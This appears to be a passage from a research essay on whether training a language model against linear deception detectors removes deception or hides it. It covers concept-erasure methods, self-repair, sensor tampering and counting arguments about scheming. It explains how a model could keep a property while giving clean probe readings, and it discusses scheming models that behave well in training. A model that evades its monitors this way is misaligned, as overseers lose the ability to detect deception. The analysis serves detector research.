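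Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on Parity and tested them, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. INLP lowered their relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, respectively, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. On a task where chance is 50%, a loss of 0.71 would take a model from 98% accuracy to about 64%.

These deletions were incomplete. The activations have 768 entries, Jiang allowed at most 256 deletions, and only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance within that limit. New probes on Parity still averaged 0.54 for Pythia and 0.64 for Mamba. The comparison is much weaker on Dyck-2, because deleting 256 random directions lowered Pythia's score by 0.42. Both pretrained models are small, with 160 and 130 million parameters, and the tasks, unlike deception, have exact answers that a program can compute. The results are good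 evidence that the persistence condition often holds for a detector that reads one direction, and they suggest that the condition is much harder to satisfy when a detector reads everything a linear probe can find.

### How one change can do the work of many

INLP had to remove dozens or hundreds of directions. Another method, LEACE, changes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, after which no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. The counts differ because the two methods remove different directions.

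LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is based on a theorem that Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. The theorem applies to activations divided into classes by whether the property is present. The classes all have the same mean activation if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. The logistic loss, the usual choice for training probes, is convex.

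If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction under a convex loss. A linear predictor's output for a class mean is its average output for that class, so by convexity, replacing each activation with its class mean can't raise the expected loss. When the means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every activation, and predicting that constant does at least as well as the original predictor.

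The converse follows from the gradient. Suppose a fraction p of the activations have the property, and start from the constant predictor that outputs p for all of them. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the probe's weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the property. If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step in the opposite direction gives a linear predictor that beats the constant.

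To remove the property, then, it is enough to make the means equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a yes-or-no property, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀, overall mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction in brackets depends on the activation and sets how far LEACE moves h. LEACE always moves h along δ, the line between the two class means.

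A made-up example with eight replies shows the difference from INLP. The first entry of the activation is 1 if the reply is deceptive and −1 if it is honest. The second is 4 if the question is medical and 0 otherwise. Most of the deceptive replies are to medical questions.

| Replies | Original activation | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 deceptive, medical | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 3) |
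| 1 deceptive, other | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 1 honest, medical | (−1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| 3 honest, other | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two groups uses only the first entry, so INLP sets that entry to zero. But the second entry, which encodes the topic, still averages 3 for the deceptive replies and 1 for the honest ones, so a new classifier can label six of the eight replies correctly from the topic. A second round of INLP removes the topic too, leaving nothing. LEACE also sets the first entry to zero, but it subtracts the first entry's original value from the second as well. This single change along the direction (1, 1) makes the second entry average 2 in both groups.

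INLP deletes the direction that a classifier reads and leaves everything at right angles to it, including any remaining difference between the means of the two groups. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why such a difference usually remains. INLP's classifiers are support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two groups, so their direction depends on the points at the edges of the groups, while the means depend on all the points. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single projection along the difference in means removed gender from word embeddings as thoroughly as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

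LEACE differs slightly from that projection. In the eight-reply example, a perpendicular projection along (1, 1) through the centre of the data would also equalise the means, but it would move the activations by an average squared distance of 3.5, while LEACE moves them by 2. The two methods give the same result when the activations have equal variance in every direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under this condition and with a mean of zero, deleting a concept's direction is a special case of LEACE.

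A property with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions, because the differences between the k class means span at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP on 18 part-of-speech categories in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still identify the categories slightly better than by guessing.

The choice of method affects what amnesic probing can show. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the original BERT experiments. To remove the grammatical relations between words, INLP used 779 directions, more than the 768 entries in a BERT activation, so some of them must have been redundant. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random deletions lowered it even further, to 4.7%.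 With LEACE, the removal took 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random deletions. BERT therefore appears to use grammatical relations, but much less than the INLP result alone would suggest. Jiang's estimates of how much the small networks depend on a property probably also include some unintended damage of this kind. The random controls rule out harm from the number of deletions, but not from the loss of other features that correlate with the property.

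### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal class means hide a property only from linear predictors, and only on the data as a whole. In the eight-reply example after LEACE, the second entry is −1 or 3 for every deceptive reply and 1 or 5 for every honest one. A nonlinear detector that can pick out separate values still classifies all eight replies correctly, and even a plain threshold at 2 gets six right. The threshold result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of errors is not a convex loss.

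Sometimes a linear method has nothing to remove. Suppose an activation has two entries, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is present when they match. The mean activation is (0, 0) whether or not the property is present, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. But the product of the two entries is 1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent. Every linear probe trained in the usual way will give a constant reading for this property, and the persistence condition holds trivially.

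Real activations also contain nonlinear traces. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, the accuracy was 81.6%. Later layers can make such a trace linear. In the first layer of Jiang's Dyck-2 Mamba, a small neural network recovered the bracket count about 6 percentage points more accurately than a linear probe did, but the gap had almost disappeared one layer later.

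Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each eraser on activations that had already passed through the earlier ones. They removed part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA-7B and measured how many bits the model needed to predict each byte of text. This rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. Little of the part-of-speech information the model used therefore survived in nonlinear form, or at least not enough to make up for the loss.

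Removing nonlinear traces as well is much harder. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that follows the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead of the weights of a linear one. But earlier erasers built to defeat one type of nonlinear predictor did not work well against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect against nonlinear predictors in general without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the property in encrypted form, and detecting it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

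A linear trace can survive too, within groups. Consider only the medical replies in the example after LEACE: the deceptive ones have a second entry of 3 and the honest one has 5. For the other questions the values are −1 and 1. A separate linear probe for each topic would make no mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that this is a general problem whenever the property correlates with another yes-or-no label, such as the topic. Suppose an eraser makes the means equal within each topic, so that they depend only on the topic, and call them m₁ and m₀. Let π₁ be the share of medical questions among deceptive replies and π₀ their share among honest ones. The overall means of the two types of reply then differ by

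(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if topic and deception are unrelated, or if the eraser has also removed every linear trace of the topic. Otherwise the property remains linearly readable, either overall or within topics. He and colleagues found this with chest X-rays, where a model's activations revealed whether a patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, a probe trained on all the images did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

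A refitted probe that scores no better than chance does not establish that the property has gone, because the test may have been too weak to detect it. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) analyse probes for demographic information in text when only a fraction α of the texts contain any. The AUROC compares pairs of texts, one from each group, and even a perfect probe is at chance on the (1 − α)² of pairs in which neither text contains a clue. With α = 0.3, the highest possible AUROC is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755, and on a small sample an imperfect probe can easily score close to chance. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as underpowered instead of concluding that the model is unbiased. They also show that if a property's encoding lies on a curved surface such as a sphere, the straight-line distance between two classes can't exceed the sphere's diameter, which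 limits how well a linear probe can separate them.

### Probes that read features other than the property

So far the probe has been reading the property, or one copy of it. Many probes also read something else, which is another way a reading can be clean while the property remains. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can read something else even under conditions that seem ideal for it.

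They assume that the activation splits into two separate parts, features that the property causes and features that belong to some other task. The first part alone predicts the property with 100% accuracy, so the second can't improve the probe's accuracy. They also assume that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely. Finally, they assume that the other features also happen to predict the property for the examples nearest the ideal probe's boundary. Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the other features.

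Four activations (h₁, h₂) are enough to see why. The property is present in (1, 1) and (3, −1) and absent in (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), so the sign of h₁ always gives the right answer. A probe that reads only h₁ has a margin of 1, set by (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Tilting the probe's direction towards h₂ moves these two activations further from the boundary and brings the other two, which start at a distance of 3, closer. The margin is widest, at √2 or about 1.41, when both entries have equal weight. A probe trained to maximize the margin therefore reads h₁ + h₂, even though the sign of h₂ gives the wrong answer for two of the four activations.

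The activation (1, −3) has the same first entry as (1, 1), so the property is still present, but the reading is −2 and the probe classifies the property as absent. Whenever a probe puts weight on a feature that can vary independently of the property, a large enough change in that feature produces a clean reading. The theorem does not guarantee that a real network produces such an activation.

The same flaw affects INLP, which uses trained classifiers to choose what to delete. Deleting the direction (1, 1) turns (3, −1) into (2, −2), so part of the property remains, and turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases the other feature as well. It also turns (5, 1) into (2, −2), reversing the sign of the second entry. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession without using information about gender. One round of INLP to remove gender mixes the two features,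 and the classifier's predictions begin to depend on gender. They prove that later rounds cannot undo the mixing, and that enough rounds can reduce every activation to zero.

Their experiments on one synthetic and three real text datasets agreed with the theory. As the correlation between the property and the main task grew, INLP removed more of the information needed for the task, until the classifier was guessing at random. They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while making a probe fail. On most datasets, this left about as much of the property in the network as ordinary training did. A later section covers how language models respond to similar pressure.

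Later work supports the main conclusion but narrows its scope. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight deception probes, and each had learned to track something other than truth in at least one case. Adding training examples that separated truth from obedience fixed the problem for a new probe, as expected, because such examples break the correlation that the theorem assumes. LEACE avoids the part of the problem that comes from classifiers, because it uses means and covariances and never looks for a margin. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction, classing LEACE as covariance-based and INLP as predictive. But the difference between two class means also includes any correlated features, such as the topic in the eight-reply example. The proof by He and colleagues implies that no eraser avoids this entirely.

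### Networks that compensate for missing parts

In the two-copy example, both copies are always present. A network could also have a backup that becomes active only when something else fails, and ordinary activations would not reveal it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports behaviour of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family.

The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. For each prompt, they disabled one attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, by replacing its output with the output it produces for a different prompt. They then measured the logit of the model's original answer, meaning the answer's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so one can calculate each layer's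 direct contribution to this score with and without the disabled layer.

For most layers, disabling the layer lowered the score of the leading answer by less than the layer's own direct contribution, even though later layers that rely on it should also have been impaired. When an attention layer was missing, a later one often contributed more. Some of the later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it by less. Around the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that had earlier been offered as an explanation for such backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by itself and so favor networks that still work when this happens.

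A hypothetical detector that reads only the disabled layer's output illustrates the persistence condition. It would detect nothing related to the actual prompt, but the model would still lean towards the right answer. The same behaviour can therefore come from different internal states. However, the experiments used no detector, and the researchers created the unusual states by hand. A network running normally may never enter them.

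Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on a much wider range of text and in several families of models. They disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right token and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found repair in many heads, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

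Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from rescaling. Before computing its output, the network divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's contribution tends to shorten the activation, so the division makes all the remaining contributions larger. This raises the right token's score, but no component has taken over the missing head's job, so it shouldn't count as a second realisation of what the head did.

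A related kind of compensation occurs even when nothing has been disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 exact opposites. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Some of what looks like repair after a deletion may therefore be the next layer's usual correction shrinking because there is less to correct. A probe on a single layer can also pick up a feature that the next layer partly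 removes, so even a high reading is weak evidence about what the network goes on to do.

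## Does counting states tell us where training will end?

Jiang's deletions produced networks that still tracked parity while the original probe returned a constant reading. That shows such states exist, but Jiang made them by hand. Counting dimensions can't show that training is likely to produce them without a premise about how training selects among states. People often leave out this premise when they argue that training against the detector will probably end in such a state because a clean reading leaves thousands of dimensions free and the property could take many forms within them.

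### Why a count needs a probability measure

A level set with 4095 dimensions contains infinitely many activations, and the part of it where the property is present may contain infinitely many too. "Most of them" therefore has no meaning until we choose a probability measure, a rule that gives each region of the space a share of a total of 1. Comparing dimensions doesn't tell us where training will end. If the property is present only on a 4094-dimensional slice of the level set, a measure that spreads smoothly over the level set gives the slice a probability of zero, but a training process that moves towards the slice can still end there.

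Treating all states as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how we describe the states. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, explains this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a randomly chosen chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

- If we pick the two endpoints uniformly on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the arc between the other two corners.
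- If we pick a point uniformly along a radius and draw the chord at right angles there, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to lie within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty. One can describe a network by its weights, by the activations it produces or by the function it computes, and a uniform measure over one of these is not uniform over the others.

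The post argues against the claim that AI systems will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous. One critic replied that almost any reasonable measure makes friendly goals rare. The post's author answered that this is also a counting argument, applied to measures instead of goals. As a comparison, the author noted that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times. The author still accepts that a count is some evidence, but thinks it deserves less weight the further it is from how training works.

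### The dispute over counting arguments about AI

The best-known exchange concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a counting argument for expecting it. A model that behaves well for the right reasons needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

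Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises beyond its training data must compute a fairly specific function, but one that memorises the data can give any output elsewhere, so more functions memorise than generalise, and training should produce networks that memorise. Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all 992 training answers. Hardly any of these get even half of the other answers right, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems. By the same reasoning, larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions, but in practice wider networks usually generalise better.

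Real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though poisoned solutions lay close to its path through weight space. Gradient descent did reach such solutions when the loss rewarded them, which matters for detectors because training against a detector also adds a term to the loss.

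Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. They reject the principle because it gives contradictory results when we divide the outcomes differently. They also reject the "hazy" version of the argument, which Carlsmith prefers. In that version, he claims only that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

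Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or weight settings that compute them. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function leaves more of the program free to vary. Suppose a program has 20 bits. The general rule takes up 5 of them and the other 15 can have any values, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs use the rule. Memorising the training answers takes up 12 bits and the other 8, which may determine the answers to new questions, can have any values, so 2^8 = 256 programs memorise. Programs that use the rule therefore outnumber those that memorise by 128 to 1, even though they all compute one function and the memorising programs compute up to 256.

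This reply preserves counting as a method, but it requires a good account of how many weight settings produce each kind of network. Commenters on the essay disagreed about what such a count would show for goals. One argued that "pursue whatever goal happens to be in this slot" is a simple specification that leaves the goal to chance, so a simplicity-weighted count can still favour unwanted goals. Another asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weighting. Most lottery tickets lose, so we can infer that any one ticket will probably lose, but only because each has the same chance of winning.

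The second commenter also pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a system to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A huge number of strange strategies would have fitted the new episodes too, so counting the strategies that fit could not have predicted the improvement.

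Hubinger had asked a similar question before the dispute began, in a talk called *How likely is deceptive alignment?* The talk describes a model that can sort its training examples equally well by colour or by shape. Gradient descent always finds the colour rule, although counting the two rules would suggest even odds.

Belrose and Pope's objection defeats any argument that infers the result of training directly from the size of a level set, but it does not show that the predicted result is unlikely. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify such a low figure, which would require positive evidence about which solutions gradient descent tends to find. A weak form of the hazy argument also still holds, because someone without any such evidence has no basis for dismissing either outcome.

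### Weighing solutions by volume

The volume hypothesis is a proposal about which solutions training favours. According to it, among all weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more of weight space than those that don't, so almost any method of finding a fit will find one that generalises well. If this is right, a count could predict where training will end after all, provided that it measures volume in weight space.

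Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured such volumes. Their measure is the distribution from which developers draw a network's random starting weights. They start from the trained weights, pick a random direction and move along it until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, a small change in behaviour. Repeating this for many directions gives the volume of the region reachable in straight lines. With a uniform measure, the formula is

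volume = Vₙ · E[rⁿ]

where n is the number of weights, r the distance to the edge of the region in a random direction, E the average over directions, and Vₙ the volume of a ball of radius 1.

The exponent makes these volumes extremely sensitive to distance. With 31 million weights, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10^134,000 times the volume. The exponent also makes a plain average unreliable, because a few rare directions with large r account for most of the true value, and a random sample nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using information the optimiser has already collected, and correct for the resulting bias. It is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

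For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a network this similar at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They expected the volume to fall during training, because a network that has learned more needs more precise weights, and it did. They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, which was trained to get certain images wrong. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training but ended with the smaller one. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's around step 30,000, when its loss on ordinary held-out images and its loss on the images it was trained to get wrong also diverged strongly. These results fit the volume hypothesis. But they think its strongest version, on which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume and their fit to the data, is probably false.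 When the loss surface is steeper in some directions than others, gradient descent narrows the spread of weights much faster along the steep ones, so it doesn't sample in those proportions even within one region.

A more direct test compares gradient descent with the typical solution by volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) makes this comparison for networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so volume is the number of weight settings. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, which gives far too many settings to list, so the paper uses a random walk to estimate how many settings reach each level of accuracy. Among settings with no training errors, the estimated counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, and a setting drawn at random would almost certainly have an accuracy near that peak. The results for the smallest network on MNIST,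 a set of handwritten digits, were as follows.

| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical perfect fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Gradient descent did better than the typical solution by at least 5.4 percentage points in all 18 combinations of three networks, two datasets and three training-set sizes. The gap generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier tests disagreed, since those that contradicted the volume hypothesis used at most 32 training examples and those that supported it used many more. A volume estimate would have been a poor predictor of the result of training with 30 images and a somewhat better one with 600.

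Training seems to miss some solutions because their regions are small. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST images and others on 1% of them. The weights from the full dataset also fit the 1% almost perfectly and generalise much better, yet training on the 1% never produces them. Their volume, measured on the small dataset, is far smaller than that of the solutions that training on the 1% finds. On two other tasks, however, training found solutions with less volume than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that training may find small solutions there because there are many of them. This is difficult to check because volume estimates cover one region at a time.

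Gradient descent can also succeed where random sampling fails. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a problem very close to the detector's. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from fewer linear readings than it has entries, so infinitely many matrices fit. The true matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few of them. A simple network represents its guess as a product of weight matrices. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the true matrix well in such problems. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of networks, drawing weights at random until they fit the readings works less well as the network gets wider, and eventually does no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the readings. Random drawing improves as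 the network gets deeper, and in the linear case it becomes perfect in the limit. So even in a problem simple enough for proofs, how well volume predicts training depends on the architecture.

To apply the volume hypothesis to a detector, we would have to take the weight settings that give clean readings and compare the volume of those that keep the property with the volume of those that lack it. None of these four studies involves a detector, so they don't show which volume is larger. Training against a detector usually starts from a network that has already learned its task, so the volumes near that network matter more than the chance of drawing a solution from random weights.

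### Real activations fill only part of the space

The dimension count treats every list of 4096 numbers as a possible activation, but networks produce only some of them. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated that the activations of image-recognition networks lie on surfaces whose dimension is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in a layer. If activations lie on a smooth surface of dimension m, k readings generally leave m − k dimensions free. With m = 50, ten readings leave 40 dimensions instead of 4086.

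With enough readings, at most one state on the surface fits them all. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, almost any choice of 2m + 1 linear readings is enough to tell apart any two points on a smooth, closed surface of dimension m. For m = 50, that is 101 readings. The level set in the full space still has 3995 dimensions, but it meets the surface in at most one point. A user who knew that the network would stay on the surface could work out the entire activation from the readings.

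Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao and, separately, David Donoho developed in the mid-2000s, makes a similar point about sparse states. Suppose each activation is a combination of d possible features, of which at most s are active at once. If W is the matrix of readings and a lists how strongly each feature is active, the readings are Wa. The central condition is that, for some constant δ below 1,

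(1 − δ)|v|² ≤ |Wv|² ≤ (1 + δ)|v|²

for every v with at most 2s active features. Alexander and colleagues use a version of this condition for low-rank matrices. It guarantees that two sparse states never share their readings: the difference v between them has at most 2s active features, and if the readings were equal then Wv would be zero, which the left-hand inequality allows only if v is zero. Random readings satisfy the condition with high probability once their number reaches a constant times s·log(d/s).

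With 4096 features and 20 of them active, s·log(d/s) is 20 × ln(204.8), or about 106, but the constant factor matters in practice. Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2012) proved that about 2s·ln(d/s) + 5s/4 random readings are enough to recover a given sparse state with high probability, by choosing the state that matches the readings and whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. Here, that comes to 238 readings. They leave 3858 dimensions free, but only one of the states that match them has 20 or fewer active features.

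A made-up example with four features and two readings shows the mechanism. Let the readings be

r₁ = a₁ + a₃ + a₄ and r₂ = a₂ + a₃ − a₄

and suppose that both equal 3. The states that match form a plane. If only one feature can be active, the state has to be (0, 0, 3, 0), because the first feature alone would make r₂ zero, the second alone would make r₁ zero, and the fourth would give the readings opposite signs.

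This is the best argument against drawing strong conclusions from the dimension count, but it rests on several assumptions. The states have to be sparse, the user has to know the feature directions, the noise has to be small, and the readings have to be spread across all the features. Most detectors don't meet the last requirement, since they read one direction or a handful chosen for their link to a single concept. With 20 active features, a detector must read at least 40 directions to give every sparse state its own reading, and reducing those readings to a verdict discards even more information.

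Training can also break the sparsity assumption. In the small example, the state (3, 3, 0, 0) gives the same readings of 3 and 3, but with two active features instead of one. The recovery method would still return (0, 0, 3, 0), because its entries have a smaller total, and that would be the wrong state. Networks have sparse or low-dimensional activations because of their earlier training and inputs, and the detector's term in the loss does nothing to preserve this. Gradient descent could activate extra features, or change which directions represent them, if that lowered the loss. The structure of ordinary activations therefore limits how often states share a reading in normal use, but it guarantees less about a network that has been trained against the readings.

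### Rare states that a search still finds

Human colour vision shows that a match can be very rare in ordinary scenes and still be possible to produce deliberately. In *Frequency of Metamerism in Natural Scenes*, Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006) measured how often two surfaces are metameric, meaning that they look the same in one light and different in another. They compared surfaces under a bluish and a yellowish daylight, using 50 images of natural scenes that recorded a full spectrum at each point. Between about one in a million and one in ten thousand pairs were metameric, depending on how large a difference they required. Metamers are rare in these scenes partly because natural spectra are smooth and vary in only a few main ways. A raw dimension count leaves this out and might suggest that metamers are everywhere, because three cone responses leave a great many dimensions of the spectrum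 free.

Colour screens, by contrast, produce metamers all the time. To match a colour, a screen must set three light intensities to produce the right three cone responses, which means solving three equations in three unknowns. A solution exists for every colour within the screen's range, and a 4K screen computes one for each of about 8 million pixels, many times a second.

Foster and colleagues also report a figure that is closer to what the user of a detector needs. Among pairs that looked the same in one light, between about 1% and 10% looked different in the other. A user with a clean reading needs to know how often the property is present among states with that reading, rather than among all states. Even this frequency holds only for the process that produced the sample, so the figure for natural scenes can't be carried over to screens.

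Paul Christiano gives an example from number theory in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Nearly all composite numbers fail after a few tries, but a rare kind, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

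There are 646 Carmichael numbers and 50,847,534 primes below one billion. If we pick numbers at random from this range and keep one that passes for every a, it is prime with a probability of about 99.999%. But suppose we search for a number that passes and also has some property P. If P is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, P could be "a multiple of 11 greater than 100". No prime qualifies, so a search that works upwards from 100 skips every prime and returns 561.

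In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors showing a good outcome, and a Carmichael number corresponds to a plan that tampers with the sensors. The analogy applies to detectors if passing means a clean reading, a prime is a state without the property, and P is doing well at the task. States that give a clean reading but keep the property may be one in a million. If the property helps with the task and the honest alternatives score worse, a search for low loss will still favour those rare states. If the honest alternatives score just as well, the rare states lose that advantage.

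Better tests can remove the problem, at least for primes. The Miller–Rabin test looks at intermediate values of the same calculation. With a = 2 and n = 561, 2^560 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime, but 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. For a prime, only 1 and n − 1 can have a square with remainder 1, so 561 must be composite. Christiano knows of no case where two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no efficient test can tell them apart. But he gives only about a 20% chance that such a test always exists in a form strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Mathematicians also took a long time to find the tests for primes, and a developer might have a working detector for years before anyone discovers the better one.

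### Existence, frequency and reachability

The argument from counting runs together three claims about states that keep the property and give a clean reading:

1. Such states exist.
2. Such states are common under some stated measure.
3. Gradient descent, starting from a particular network with a particular loss, can reach one.

Training can only reach a state that exists, so if the persistence condition fails, no amount of training will find such a state. A state doesn't have to be common for training to reach it, and being common doesn't guarantee that training will. Carmichael numbers are rare, but a search with the right extra condition finds one. Functions that memorise addition problems vastly outnumber those that add correctly, but training finds the ones that add correctly. A measure over states helps predict where training will end only if training behaves somewhat like sampling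 from that measure, and the results of Pakman and colleagues suggest that the degree to which it does varies by setting.

One argument on alignment forums is that when a developer trains against a detector, only the states that training can reach matter. The developer would then need to show only that gradient descent will not find the detector's blind spots. This is a weaker requirement than showing that there are none, which is probably impossible for a detector that reads a few directions. Researchers can also study gradient descent directly. They could examine the reason for each proposed change to the weights, and so check whether a falling reading comes from losing the property or from moving it to where the detector doesn't read.

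The argument is correct about what has to be shown, but showing it may be hard. Ordinary training avoided the poisoned solutions near its path, and adding a single term to the loss led gradient descent to them. So evidence that a network doesn't reach a blind spot under one loss doesn't carry over to a different loss, such as one that includes a detector's reading.

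## Why does gradient descent reach a nearby state?

A detector's term in the loss affects the weights only through its gradient, so we need that gradient to predict where the term would lead training. For a linear probe, the gradient is simple to write down.

### The gradient of a reading

Suppose training penalises the squared difference between a reading and some clean value c:

L(h) = ½(w · h − c)²

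where w has length one. The gradient with respect to the activation is

∇L = (w · h − c) w

The bracket is a single number, so the gradient always lies along w. A step of size η replaces h with h − η(w · h − c)w, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η. If η is between 0 and 2, the error shrinks towards zero and the activation ends at

h′ = h₀ − (w · h₀ − c)w

where h₀ is the starting activation. This is the formula that we used to test the persistence condition. It gives the closest point of the level set, and everything at right angles to w stays as it was.

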